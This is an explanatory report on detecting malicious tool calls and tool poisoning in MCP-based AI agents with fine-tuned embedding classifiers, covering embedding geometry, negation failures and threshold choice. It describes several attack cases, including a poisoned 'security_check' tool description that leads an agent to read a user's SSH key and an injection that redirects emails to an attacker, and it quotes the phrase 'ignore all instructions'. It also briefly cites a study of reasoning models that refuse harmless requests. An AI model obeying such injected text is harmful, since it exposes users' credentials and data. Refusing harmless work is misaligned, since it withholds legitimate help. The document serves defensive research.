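# Classifying malicious intent in natural-language tool calls with fine-tuned embedding models

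## Tool calls, malicious text and embedding models

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through software tools, for example by searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a message. The model and its tools exchange mostly text, and someone who can write even a little of that text can sometimes steer the agent. One defence is a classifier that reads the text as it passes between them and estimates how likely it is to be malicious. An inexpensive way to build one is to take a text embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, and train it further on examples that people have labelled benign or malicious.

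### One tool call, step by step

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, after a fourfold rise within the year. MCP involves three pieces of software. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the host as the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, the client as the component inside the host that maintains the connection to a server, and the server as the external program that offers the tools.

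Usually, before the user asks for anything, the client sends a `tools/list` request and the server replies with its catalogue of tools. In the weather example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the entry has a name, `get_weather`, a description, "Get current weather information for a location", and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and explains each in words. The host copies all of this into the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes anything. The user might then ask whether to take a coat in New York. The model picks `get_weather` and writes the argument `"location": "New York"`, and the client sends both to the server as a `tools/call` request, which is the tool call itself. The server runs the function and returns the result, 72°F and partly cloudy. The model reads it and either answers the user or calls another tool.

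A classifier can read text at four points on this path.

| Text | Who wrote it | When the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description and input schema | The server's developer | When it plans, and again when it fills in arguments |
| User's request | The user | At the start of the task |
| Tool name and arguments | The agent's own model, after reading the two texts above and any earlier results | When it acts |
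| Tool result | The server, or whoever wrote the web page, email or file that the server fetched | When it decides what to do next |

Few systems check any of this. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, traced tool descriptions through the code of eleven agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) and found that none validates a description before the model reads it. Huang and colleagues tested seven clients, and five had no such check either. Users are not much of a safeguard, since they rarely see a full description, and some approval dialogs hide the end of a long argument behind a horizontal scroll bar. The Model Context Protocol's specification page recommends that clients show tool inputs to the user and validate results before the model reads them, but it does not specify what validating a result would involve.

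### Three things that people call malicious

Sometimes the attacker is the user, who might ask an agent to write and send phishing emails. In that case, every tool works as its developer intended. AgentHarm, a benchmark of 110 harmful agent tasks, covers this case, and Shaikh and Montaruli cite it for refusal rates of 22% to 85%, depending on the model.

In prompt injection, the user is honest, but a third party writes text to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The text can be in a tool result, such as a fetched email, or in a tool's description, where the attack is called tool poisoning. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tool poisoning on 45 real servers, gives the example of a tool named `security_check`. Its description tells the agent to read the user's private SSH key (a login credential) before any file operation, and presents this as a permission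 check. When the user later asks for a new file, the agent first reads the key with a legitimate file-reading tool. The poisoned tool never runs, so a classifier given only calls and results doesn't receive the malicious description.

Injections in tool descriptions also look different from those in tool results. When Wang and colleagues took attack texts from benchmarks of poisoned tool results and pasted them into tool descriptions, almost none worked. They attribute this to the texts containing only an action, while a working description also needs a trigger ("before any file operation") and a plausible reason. A classifier trained on one kind of injection may therefore have had few training examples that resemble the other.

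Manipulated arguments are harder to see. In another *MCPTox* example, the user asks the agent to email john@example.com, and a poisoned description elsewhere in the context tells the agent to change the recipient to the attacker's address for "secure routing". The resulting call to a legitimate email tool is well formed, so only a reader who can compare it with the user's request could notice the change. Other manipulated arguments are visible in the call's text, such as a shell command where a city name belongs. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, reports cases of "tool parameter injection" in which attackers ran arbitrary commands through unsanitised arguments.

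### What the label records

A malicious-intent classifier predicts the label that a dataset builder attached to a text. Builders assign these labels in different ways, and in the two examples here they had no access to what an attacker wanted. For GenTel-Shield, a prompt-injection detector, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GenTel-Safe*, gathered prompts from Reddit, a jailbreak-sharing site and ordinary instruction datasets, and domain experts sorted them into harmful injection attacks and benign samples. In *MCPTox*, the poisoned descriptions are labelled malicious because language models were instructed to write them that way, and people then checked that each attack could work with the server's real tools.

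The classifier estimates $P(y = \text{malicious} \mid x)$, where $x$ is the text and $y$ is the builder's label. If the right label depends on facts that are not in $x$, more training will not supply them.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) generated 4,200 pairs of work emails that differ in a single clause. One version asserts authority, for instance by stating that company policy already allows the user's email assistant to send acknowledgments, while the other just mentions that an automated reply would be fine. Whether the agent should reply depends on what the user asked it to do. For example, a request to confirm receipt authorises a reply, but a request to summarise pending legal mail does not. Given only the emails, Meta's detectors Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 separated the two versions with AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59, where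 0.5 is chance.

Those scores are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because the detectors look for phrases like "ignore all instructions" and the emails contain none. A classifier trained on these pairs could probably learn to spot a claim of authority, but it could not learn from the email whether the claim is true.

### From text to vector

Before an embedding model can compare texts, a tokenizer cuts each one into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The encoder, typically a transformer network such as BERT (which Google released in 2018), then computes one vector per token. Each layer of the network mixes information between tokens, so "key" gets a different vector in "read the SSH key" than in "the key finding". Pooling reduces the token vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$ to a single embedding, most often by taking their mean:

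$$e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

The embedding is the same size however long the text is (768 numbers for BERT-base), so the same classifier can process a one-word argument or a page-long tool result.

To compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

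Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$, it is 24/25, or 0.96.

BERT's own vectors are poor at capturing sentence similarity. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) measured how well cosine similarity reproduces human ratings of sentence similarity, as a rank correlation times 100, averaged over seven datasets. Mean-pooled BERT vectors scored 54.8, and the vector of the special marker at the start of the text, another common choice, scored 29.2. Both scored lower than averages of GloVe vectors, an older method with one fixed vector per word, which scored 61.3.

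Their remedy was to train the encoder on pairs. Both sentences go through the same encoder, and a small classifier receives the two embeddings together with their difference, $|u - v|$, and predicts whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The errors flow back into the encoder's weights. After one pass over about a million labelled pairs, the base-size model scored 74.9. Reimers and Gurevych also offer a version for triplets, with an anchor $a$, a related text $p$ and an unrelated text $n$:

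$$\max(\lVert a - p \rVert - \lVert a - n \rVert + \epsilon,\; 0)$$

Here the loss reaches zero once the related text is nearer than the unrelated one by the margin $\epsilon$.

Speed was the original motive for Sentence-BERT. Plain BERT compares two sentences by processing them together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes 49,995,000 runs of the network, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. Sentence-BERT runs the network once per sentence to produce an embedding, which takes about 5 seconds for all 10,000, and then compares the embeddings with very fast arithmetic.

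### Contrastive pretraining

Having people label a million sentence pairs is expensive, but the web has many pairs that don't need labels. For the embedding model E5, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, collected 1.3 billion pairs by matching Reddit posts with their comments, questions with upvoted answers, and titles with the passages below them. They trained a first model on all the pairs and kept a pair only if that model ranked the true partner among the top two against a million random passages, which left about 270 million.

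Training is contrastive: it moves the embeddings of true pairs together and those of other pairs apart. For a query $q_i$ with true partner $p_i$ and wrong partners $p_{ij}^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{s(q_i, p_i)}}{e^{s(q_i, p_i)} + \sum_j e^{s(q_i, p_{ij}^-)}}, \qquad s(q, p) = \frac{\cos(E_q, E_p)}{\tau}$$

where $E_q$ and $E_p$ are the mean-pooled embeddings. The fraction is the probability that the model would pick the true partner out of the line-up, and the loss falls as that probability approaches 1. The temperature $\tau$, 0.01 in E5, sharpens the choice. A lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity becomes a lead of 5 in $s$, which multiplies a candidate's weight by about 148.

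The wrong partners are the passages that belong to the other queries in the same training batch, so no extra passages are needed. With a batch of 32,768 pairs, each query has 32,767 wrong partners. Cutting E5's batch to about a thousand pairs lowered its average retrieval quality on six datasets from 51.6 to 45.8.

A second, shorter stage uses labelled data and adds wrong partners that are harder to rule out, such as a sentence that contradicts the query but shares most of its words. The data used in this stage affects which tasks the embeddings are good for. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned E5 only on entailment and contradiction pairs, its average score on text classification rose from 67.9 to 72.6, while its average score on retrieval fell from 42.9 to 38.3. The training pairs determine which texts are close together in the embedding space, and none of E5's pairs were about malice.

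Later models have used the same method. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) added translated sentences to the training pairs, and GenTel-Shield started from the resulting model. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes turning Romanian text-generating models into embedding models through contrastive training on about 1.2 million pairs, again with mean pooling.

### Scoring a classifier

To classify a text from its embedding, developers add a classification head, a small layer that outputs a probability that the text is malicious. The operator then picks a decision threshold, and the system flags every text that scores above it. Suppose such a classifier processes 1,000 tool descriptions, 100 of which are malicious.

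| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |

- Recall is the share of malicious texts that the classifier flags: 80/100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign texts that it flags: 45/900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are malicious: 80/125, or 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, here 0.71. It is high only when both are high.

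Plain accuracy would be 93.5%, which sounds excellent until one notices that a classifier which flags nothing at all gets 90%.

Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on the share of malicious texts in the test set. If the test set instead has 500 malicious and 500 benign descriptions, and recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, the classifier flags 400 attacks and 25 benign texts, and precision rises from 64% to 94%. The benchmark of Li and colleagues has this one-to-one balance, but traffic in a working system presumably doesn't.

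All of these figures are for a single threshold. A higher one might reduce the false positives from 45 to 9 and the detected attacks from 80 to 60, and whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed attack is. AUROC measures ranking across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random malicious text scores above a random benign one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. If two malicious texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the malicious text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs and the AUROC is 0.83. Prompt Guard's AUROC of 0.43 on the paired emails means that it scored malicious emails below benign ones slightly more often than above them. A classifier with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold the operator uses.

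### Rules, judges and small classifiers

The simplest alternative to a trained classifier is a list of patterns. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that flags a tool description if it contains instruction-like phrasing, encoded content or more than 500 characters. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios (44% recall) and flagged 9 of 125 benign descriptions from public servers (a 7.2% false-positive rate). Some of the missed attacks were not in the description, so no classifier that reads only descriptions could have caught them. Others escaped because the instruction was reworded as a policy statement or written in another language. Six of the nine flagged benign descriptions told the agent to use a neighbouring tool instead, which is normal advice in a tool description but looks a lot like an injected command.

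A large language model acting as a judge can handle paraphrase and German, and an operator can give it the user's request along with the text. But every text it checks requires a second large-model run, which costs money and keeps the agent waiting. An encoder needs far less compute. Reimers and Gurevych report processing 10,000 sentences in 5 seconds, or half a millisecond each, on a graphics card that is now several generations old, though tool results are often much longer than a sentence. Training also takes little compute, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned GenTel-Shield on one consumer graphics card.

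## Why general-purpose embeddings confuse attacks with routine operations

Suppose an agent that looks after a server receives two requests, "delete logs older than 30 days" and "delete last night's logs so nobody sees the login". The first is routine maintenance, while the second is an attempt to hide a login. A general-purpose embedding model will usually place them close together, because both are about deleting logs and its training did little to separate texts by anything finer than their subject.

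E5's contrastive loss does little to separate attacks from routine operations on the same subject. Nearly all the wrong partners in a training batch are on unrelated subjects. If the true partner leads each of them by 0.2 in cosine similarity, then at E5's temperature each wrong partner has only $e^{-20}$ times the true partner's weight, and a full batch of them produces a loss of about 0.00007. Matching the subject is often enough to reach that margin, after which the batch puts almost no pressure on the model to represent intent, such as why someone wants logs deleted. To create that pressure, the wrong partners would have to include a malicious text on the same subject. Such a text could even appear as the true partner. For example, a forum question about purging old logs and a reply about intruders who purge logs are a natural pair, and training would move their embeddings closer together.

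The scale people use to rate similarity for the standard benchmarks is also mostly about topic, as Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*. Two texts get 0 if their topics differ, 0.2 if they share a topic and little else, and 0.6 if they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. It is unclear what score two sentences should get if they differ only by a "not".

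### A constructed example

A simplified embedding might have just three axes, one for log deletion, one for another topic (invoices), and one for purpose, which is positive for benign texts and negative for malicious ones. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and rarely have one axis per concept, but the arithmetic is the same for any direction in the space.

| | Text | Log deletion | Invoices | Purpose |
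|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, benign | Delete logs older than 30 days | 0.98 | 0 | 0.20 |
| $b$, malicious | Delete last night's logs so nobody sees the login | 0.98 | 0 | −0.20 |
| $c$, benign | Send the March invoice to the client | 0 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| $d$, malicious | Send the March invoices to this outside address and don't mention it | 0 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

All four vectors have a length of almost exactly 1, so the cosine is just the sum of the products:

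$$\cos(a, b) \approx 0.98^2 - 0.20^2 = 0.92, \qquad \cos(a, c) \approx 0.20^2 = 0.04$$

A nearest-neighbour lookup gives a new text the label of the most similar stored text. If the store holds $a$, $c$ and $d$ and the new text is $b$, the similarities are 0.92, −0.04 and 0.04, so the lookup gives $b$ the same label as $a$, benign. The high similarity between $a$ and $b$ can also cause a false alarm. Some prompt-injection scanners, including Rebuff and Vigil, compare new text with a database of past attacks (Yang, 2026, *AgentTrust*). If the database contains $b$ and the threshold is 0.9, such a scanner flags $a$.

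Instead of cosine similarity, a classifier can use a linear head, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds up the results. With weights of (0, 0, −25), it scores $a$ and $c$ at −5 and $b$ and $d$ at +5, which the logistic function turns into probabilities of malice of 0.7% and 99.3%. Purpose accounts for only 4% of each vector's squared length, but the head can magnify it as much as necessary. This works less well when the purpose coordinate also varies for unrelated reasons. If rewording alone moves it by 0.3, the gap of 0.4 between the classes is not very useful.

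Lin (2025), in *Perceptual Reality Transformer*, gives a general version of the argument. Let $u$ and $u'$ be unit vectors for the content of a text and of its faithful paraphrase, with $u \cdot u' = \rho$, and let one further coordinate of size $\epsilon$ encode a qualification, such as benign purpose. The text is then $q = (u, \epsilon)$, the paraphrase is $p = (u', \epsilon)$, and a text with the same content and the opposite qualification is $n = (u, -\epsilon)$. The difference between the two similarities is

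$$\cos(q, p) - \cos(q, n) = \frac{\rho - 1 + 2\epsilon^2}{1 + \epsilon^2}$$

Cosine similarity is higher for the opposite than for the paraphrase whenever $2\epsilon^2 < 1 - \rho$. In the log example, $\epsilon$ is 0.20/0.98, or about 0.204, so the malicious opposite is closer to the original than any benign paraphrase with $\rho$ below about 0.917. "Remove month-old log files" could easily fall below that threshold.

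The example assumes a purpose coordinate of 0.20. Other assumptions call for other remedies.

| Case | In the example | What can separate $a$ from $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose is encoded but weak | Purpose is 0.20 for $a$ and −0.20 for $b$ | A head trained on the frozen encoder's embeddings |
| Purpose is not encoded | Both embeddings are (0.98, 0, 0) | Further training of the encoder itself |
| The texts are identical and only the authorisation differs | $a$ and $b$ are the same string | Information from outside the text |

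If purpose is not encoded, $a$ and $b$ have the same embedding, and any head, however large, gives them the same score.

### Negation, opposites and minimal pairs

Most published measurements use minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in only one respect, and usually start with negation. Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and used a software tool to add or remove a "not" in the first sentence of each. Cao then tested ten embedding models to see whether the original sentence was closer to its negation or to its partner. The negation was closer in 99.27% of cases when the partner was dissimilar, which is no great failing because a sentence and its negation share a subject. But the negation was also closer about half the time when the partner was roughly similar, and in about 23% of cases when the partner was a real paraphrase. For example, E5's base model gave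 "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.94 to a paraphrase and 0.97 to its negation.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested more kinds of change. Their software parses a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph by rule and generates a new sentence from it, so "the snake bites the tiger" becomes "the tiger bites the snake". They kept about 13,000 altered sentences that a separate model classified, with more than 90% confidence, as contradicting the original. Two people checked 200 of these and found that the meaning had changed in nearly all. Across 29 embedding models, the altered sentence was at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase in 31% of cases where an antonym had replaced a word, 29% for negation and 21% for swapped roles. The rate was only about 10% for removing a detail and 9% for using a more general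 word.

The small model all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored 0.92 on a combined measure of accuracy and AUROC on a dataset whose true paraphrases reuse most of the original's words, but 0.56 on a dataset with freer paraphrases. Lin's inequality predicts a drop like this, because a freer paraphrase has a lower $\rho$.

Negation is not always among the hardest changes. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extends the method across languages, so a model has to match, for example, a German sentence to the original English sentence rather than to an altered one. For models with fewer than 600 million parameters, negation was easier on all three datasets than the other three changes tested (swapped roles, antonyms and more general words). This may reflect progress, since some newer models are trained not to match a sentence with its contradiction, but the two studies also used different models,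 languages and filters.

Their result on length matters more for tool text. Performance was about 15% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences in one dataset and 16% lower in another, although each altered paragraph had only one changed sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an extreme case, using a long sentence about a US grants programme. Adding the words "very well" to the sentence left a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the two versions left 0.98, so the harmless edit moved the embedding further than the edit that reversed the meaning.

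Mean pooling is partly responsible for this confusion. If an injected clause accounts for 15 of a tool description's 300 tokens, its token vectors make up 5% of the average. The clause also changes the other vectors somewhat, but most of the embedding still comes from the legitimate description.

### Weak or missing?

All of these tests use cosine similarity, so a failure could mean that the embeddings encode the distinction weakly or not at all. Lin examined both possibilities with the same frozen encoders, using 672 synthetic trials about visual experiences, with contrasts such as "I saw a pattern" and "I imagined a pattern". By cosine similarity, the small encoder MiniLM chose the faithful paraphrase in every negation trial, but in none of the trials where a minimal edit changed duration, motion, location or a person's control over the image.

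Lin then trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers on unchanged embeddings, to tell the opposite meanings apart, and tested them on subjects and wordings absent from their training data. The probes were right 83.9% of the time on MiniLM's embeddings and 93.5% on those of MPNet, a larger encoder, so these embeddings contained most of the distinctions that cosine similarity did not separate. On the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the average was 64.0%, and the probe for motion got 37.5%, which is worse than guessing. CLIP's text embeddings may lack some distinctions, but a failed linear probe can't prove it, and a single figure like this one is unreliable with 24 subjects written from templates.

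Other evidence suggests that encoders often retain information that cosine similarity doesn't show. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how adding "not" shifts the text embeddings of a vision-language model. The shift was 31% of the embedding's length and pointed in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62 between shifts. This shared direction is a counterpart, measured in a real model, of the constructed purpose axis.

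Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, tried to identify from a chat model's internal states which of 30 personas it was playing. Across three models, nearest-neighbour search by cosine similarity reached an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.77, while a linear probe on the same states reached 0.73 to 0.97. Projecting the states onto ten directions taken from the trained probe closed more than half of the gap, but projecting them onto the ten directions along which they varied most made the search slightly worse. Persona evidently did not account for most of the variation, much as purpose is a small part of the log embeddings. The gap was far smaller for the sentiment of single sentences, so the size of the problem depends on the task. The study also used language models' internal states rather than the output of embedding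 models.

A few labelled examples can be enough to use a weak signal. Cao left the encoders frozen and gave each dimension a weight according to how much it helped to place a paraphrase nearer than a negation. For a text $t$, its paraphrase $p$ and its negation $n$, dimension $k$ contributes

$$v_k = \frac{t_k\, p_k}{\lVert t \rVert \lVert p \rVert} - \frac{t_k\, n_k}{\lVert t \rVert \lVert n \rVert}$$

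and its weight grows exponentially with the average of $v_k$ over the training examples. In the log example, take $a$ as the text, a paraphrase with the same coordinates, and $b$ in place of the negation. The log-deletion axis then contributes 0 and the purpose axis 0.08, so purpose gains weight.

Training on 200 examples raised the average accuracy of eight general-purpose models from 59% to 74% on a three-way choice that mixes negation with antonyms, where guessing gives 33%. Using 1,000 examples added only 1.4 points. But weights that Cao had learned from plain "not" sentences raised accuracy on this test by only 2.4 points. A head trained on one kind of malicious text could also transfer poorly to another.

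Changing the encoder is the more demanding remedy. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences, then fine-tuned MPNet to move each original towards its hedged versions ("will probably go") and away from its negated ones ("will not go"). Before fine-tuning, MPNet put "Global warming is real" closer to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). After fine-tuning, its similarity to the "hoax" sentence fell to 0.39 and its similarity to the "no doubt" sentence rose to 0.85.

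MPNet was also tested on NevIR, a search test in which a model must rank two documents correctly for each of two contrasting queries. Guessing gets both right 25% of the time, but the original MPNet managed only 8.1%. A score below chance is possible because a model that overlooks the negation ranks the documents in the same order both times, so it always gets one query wrong. Fine-tuning raised the score to 40.6%. It also lowered the model's average score on general retrieval from 43.1 to 35.8 and raised its classification average from 65.1 to 69.7. Worse search performance is acceptable in an encoder that only has to feed a malicious-intent classifier. However, because NevIR also relies on similarity scores, the gain doesn't establish that negation was missing from the original embeddings, where it may only have been weakly represented.

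### Tool calls and their twins

The closest measurement on tool calls themselves comes from Yang, whose system gives each action an agent attempts a verdict of allow, warn, review or block. To avoid calling a language-model judge every time, Yang tried reusing the verdict of the most similar stored action. On 98 actions whose danger depends on destination, content or purpose, this was right about 58% of the time, roughly the same as always giving the most common verdict. MiniLM embeddings did no better than matching the raw text. No similarity cut-off gave 95% precision, so accepting only the closest matches didn't help either. Benign actions and their malicious counterparts were each other's nearest neighbours. Yang did not train a classifier on the MiniLM embeddings, so the experiment shows that the lookup failed but not whether a classifier would have worked.

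Systems that reuse stored answers to ordinary questions have the same weakness. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) describes how adding a constraint to a query changes the answer it needs but barely changes its embedding. In *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026), a test of a business-data cache included 146 queries that needed a different answer from the stored one, for instance because they named another region or period. All 146 passed the embedding-similarity threshold, and only separate checks stopped the cache from returning wrong data.

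Yang argues that hand-written rules cannot separate a malicious call from its benign twin because the two look the same. This is true of only some of the examples. A database query that reads 100 rows looks different from one that pipes the whole user table to an outside program, and a classifier could learn the difference. But `kubectl get secret`, which retrieves stored credentials from a server cluster, can be identical whether an engineer runs it to debug or an attacker runs it to steal them.

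When a malicious tool call and a routine one are the same string, a classifier that reads only the string can do no better than estimate how often that string is malicious. If one such call in 1,000 is theft, the right probability for each call is 0.1%. Flagging the string raises 999 false alarms for each theft caught, and not flagging it misses every theft. Some classifiers therefore also read the user's task.

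This case is probably not typical in Yang's data. In three categories where an extra set of rules brought no improvement, Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge still gave the right verdict for 78% to 86% of actions. Most of those actions presumably contained some clue to the verdict.

The percentages from the sentence studies don't carry over to tool text, because those studies mostly use captions, news and encyclopaedia entries, with edits that are small by design. A poisoned tool description usually differs from a benign one by more than a word. The `security_check` example has a trigger, a path to a private key and an excuse. Such an attack should be easier to separate than a negated caption, at least in a short description. Manipulated arguments can be harder, since swapping an email address may change the text even less than adding "not", and neither address looks malicious by itself. That fits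 the low recall in experiments where only the arguments change. The geometry does carry over to tool text, and the loss of sensitivity in longer texts probably does too.

### Benign commands that resemble attacks

Agents spend much of their time on legitimate commands, such as "Delete the test records" and "Use the search tool first", but injected instructions are typically imperative too. A classification head can learn to treat the imperative as a sign of malice if the benign examples in its training set are mostly questions and descriptions.

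The constructed example needs just one more axis to show this. Leave the topics aside and write each text as a pair, (imperative, purpose). Suppose the benign training examples are descriptions at (0, 0.2) and the malicious ones are commands at (0.9, −0.2). The linear boundary with the widest margin runs halfway between the two points, at right angles to the line that joins them, which gives the score

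$$0.9\,(\text{imperative} - 0.45) - 0.4\,(\text{purpose})$$

with positive values on the malicious side. It classifies every training example correctly. A benign command at (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.405 − 0.08, or about 0.33, and the head flags it.

Shaikh and Montaruli's rule-based scanner made a similar mistake when it flagged descriptions that told the agent to use a neighbouring tool. False alarms in deployment on commands like "Delete Test Field" fit the same pattern. The closest measurements with trained models concern alarming vocabulary rather than the imperative. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that linear probes trained on language models' internal states to detect harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that only sounded harmful.

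In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that refuse harmless requests containing words such as "exploit" or "vulnerability". They masked one word at a time to find which words triggered the refusals, then had a language model write benign requests containing those words. Training on these requests, together with a second measure to reduce reliance on prompt formatting, cut unnecessary refusals by more than 58%.

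The same remedy works in the constructed example. Once the training set includes the benign command at (0.9, 0.2), the widest-margin boundary moves to the line where purpose is zero, so the imperative axis no longer affects the score.

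## How an embedding model is trained to classify intent

The constructed example came with a purpose axis, but in a real embedding, training has to use labelled examples to find the direction that separates malicious texts from benign ones. A program adjusts the weights, either in the head alone or in the encoder too, to bring the scores closer to the labels. In both cases, the trained model classifies every new text by the same steps.

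### From JSON to a score

An encoder reads plain text, while a tool call is a JSON object, a nested structure of named fields:

`{"name": "run_shell", "arguments": {"command": "find /var/log -mtime +30 -delete"}}`

Developers therefore serialise the call, or write it out as one string, such as `tool: run_shell; arguments.command: find /var/log -mtime +30 -delete`. They could also pass on the raw JSON, but its brackets and quotation marks would take up tokens, which mean pooling averages in with the rest. The string needs the field names because without them an address in an email's `to` field would look the same as one in its `reply_to` field.

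Benign and malicious training examples need the same format. If the benign ones are JSON and the malicious ones are bare sentences, the classification head can label nearly every example correctly just by detecting curly brackets. Researchers call this kind of feature a shortcut, because it predicts the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with malice.

Length is the next problem, because BERT and many of its descendants accept at most 512 tokens and tool results are often longer. Cutting off the excess is simple but lets an attacker put the instruction after the cut. Li and colleagues tried limits of 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens on jailbreak prompts. Most of the detectors they compared did much better at 384, which was enough for most of the jailbreak templates, and raising the limit to 512 helped little.

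The alternative is to split the text. *BEACON* (2025) describes a way to do this for nested data, though it classifies malware rather than tool calls. Most of its JSON reports exceeded the embedding model's limit of 2,048 tokens, so *BEACON* converted each report to text that kept its hierarchy, then split large objects into smaller ones while preserving the nesting.

The company StackOne sells a prompt-injection filter for tool results. The filter splits prose results into sentences because a poisoned email is mostly benign text. According to the software's page on PyPI, a repository of Python packages, the classifier scores every sentence and keeps the highest score. An injected sentence therefore gets its own embedding instead of making up 5% of an average.

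Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely in longer emails, because every extra sentence is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each benign sentence independently has a 1% chance of exceeding it, a benign email of 50 sentences has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, of being flagged. Training also needs labels for sentences rather than whole emails. If every sentence of a poisoned email were labeled "malicious", most of the malicious training examples would be harmless sentences, such as greetings and meeting times.

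Sentences can also lose their meaning when they stand alone. "Do this before every file operation" may be harmless or malicious, depending on the sentence before it. One model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, describes splitting text into overlapping windows instead of sentences. Each window is 256 tokens long and starts 192 tokens after the previous one, so any passage of up to 64 tokens is complete in at least one window. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) still splits text into sentences but computes two embeddings for each, one in isolation and one in context, and joins them into a single vector of 2,048 numbers.

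The encoder then processes each piece and pools the token vectors. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each dimension instead of the mean, might preserve more of a short malicious clause, but developers mostly keep the pooling the encoder used in pretraining. The choice of encoder may matter more. StackOne fine-tuned MiniLM and a similarly sized version of another encoder, DeBERTa, and found DeBERTa "materially worse". The company attributes the difference to the pretraining task, but a vendor's comparison of two models is weak evidence about the cause.

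Last comes the head. The simplest is the linear head from the log example, known as logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot e + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ has one weight for each number in the embedding $e$, and $b$ is a constant. For a 768-number embedding, the head has 769 weights.

### Choosing a threshold

Many classifiers flag a text when $p$ exceeds 0.5. This is the right threshold if $p$ is an accurate probability and a missed attack does as much harm as a false alarm. If a missed attack is nine times as harmful, the right threshold is 0.1.

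But $p$ is rarely an accurate probability for live traffic, because attacks make up a far larger share of training sets. Suppose that half of the training texts are malicious, that one text in 1,000 is malicious in use, and that nothing else differs. In the training set, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a text is malicious are 9 to 1. In use, the odds are 999 times lower, so the probability is about 0.9%. A text would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being malicious.

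Operators can avoid this arithmetic by choosing the threshold on validation data, which are labelled texts not used in training. For example, an operator who can tolerate false alarms on 1% of benign texts can score 1,000 benign validation texts and set the threshold so that only ten score above it. The actual false-positive rate on similar texts is then likely to be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. With 100 benign validation texts and one allowed false alarm, it could be as high as 5%. The final test needs a third set of texts, because choosing the threshold on the test set would fit it to chance features of those texts and make the classifier look better than it is.

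A false-positive limit is only one way to choose a threshold. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tried 17 thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90 for their main detector and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. For another variant, they chose the threshold with the highest recall among those that kept precision at 70% or more and the false-positive rate within one percentage point of a reference classifier's. Accuracy is a reasonable target for their test sets, where about half of the texts are harmful, but in traffic with few attacks it would favour a threshold that flags almost nothing.

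Some detectors catch very few attacks when false positives are strictly limited. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) measures recall at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. On one of its benchmarks, which includes hard negatives (benign texts that look like attacks), the open-source scanner LLM Guard caught none of the attacks at the 1% limit and 0.3% at the 5% limit. *PromptShield* (2025) reports a less extreme result. At one threshold, Meta's Prompt Guard detected 22.8% of attacks and wrongly blocked 3% of harmless inputs, a rate the researchers considered too high for any model provider to accept.

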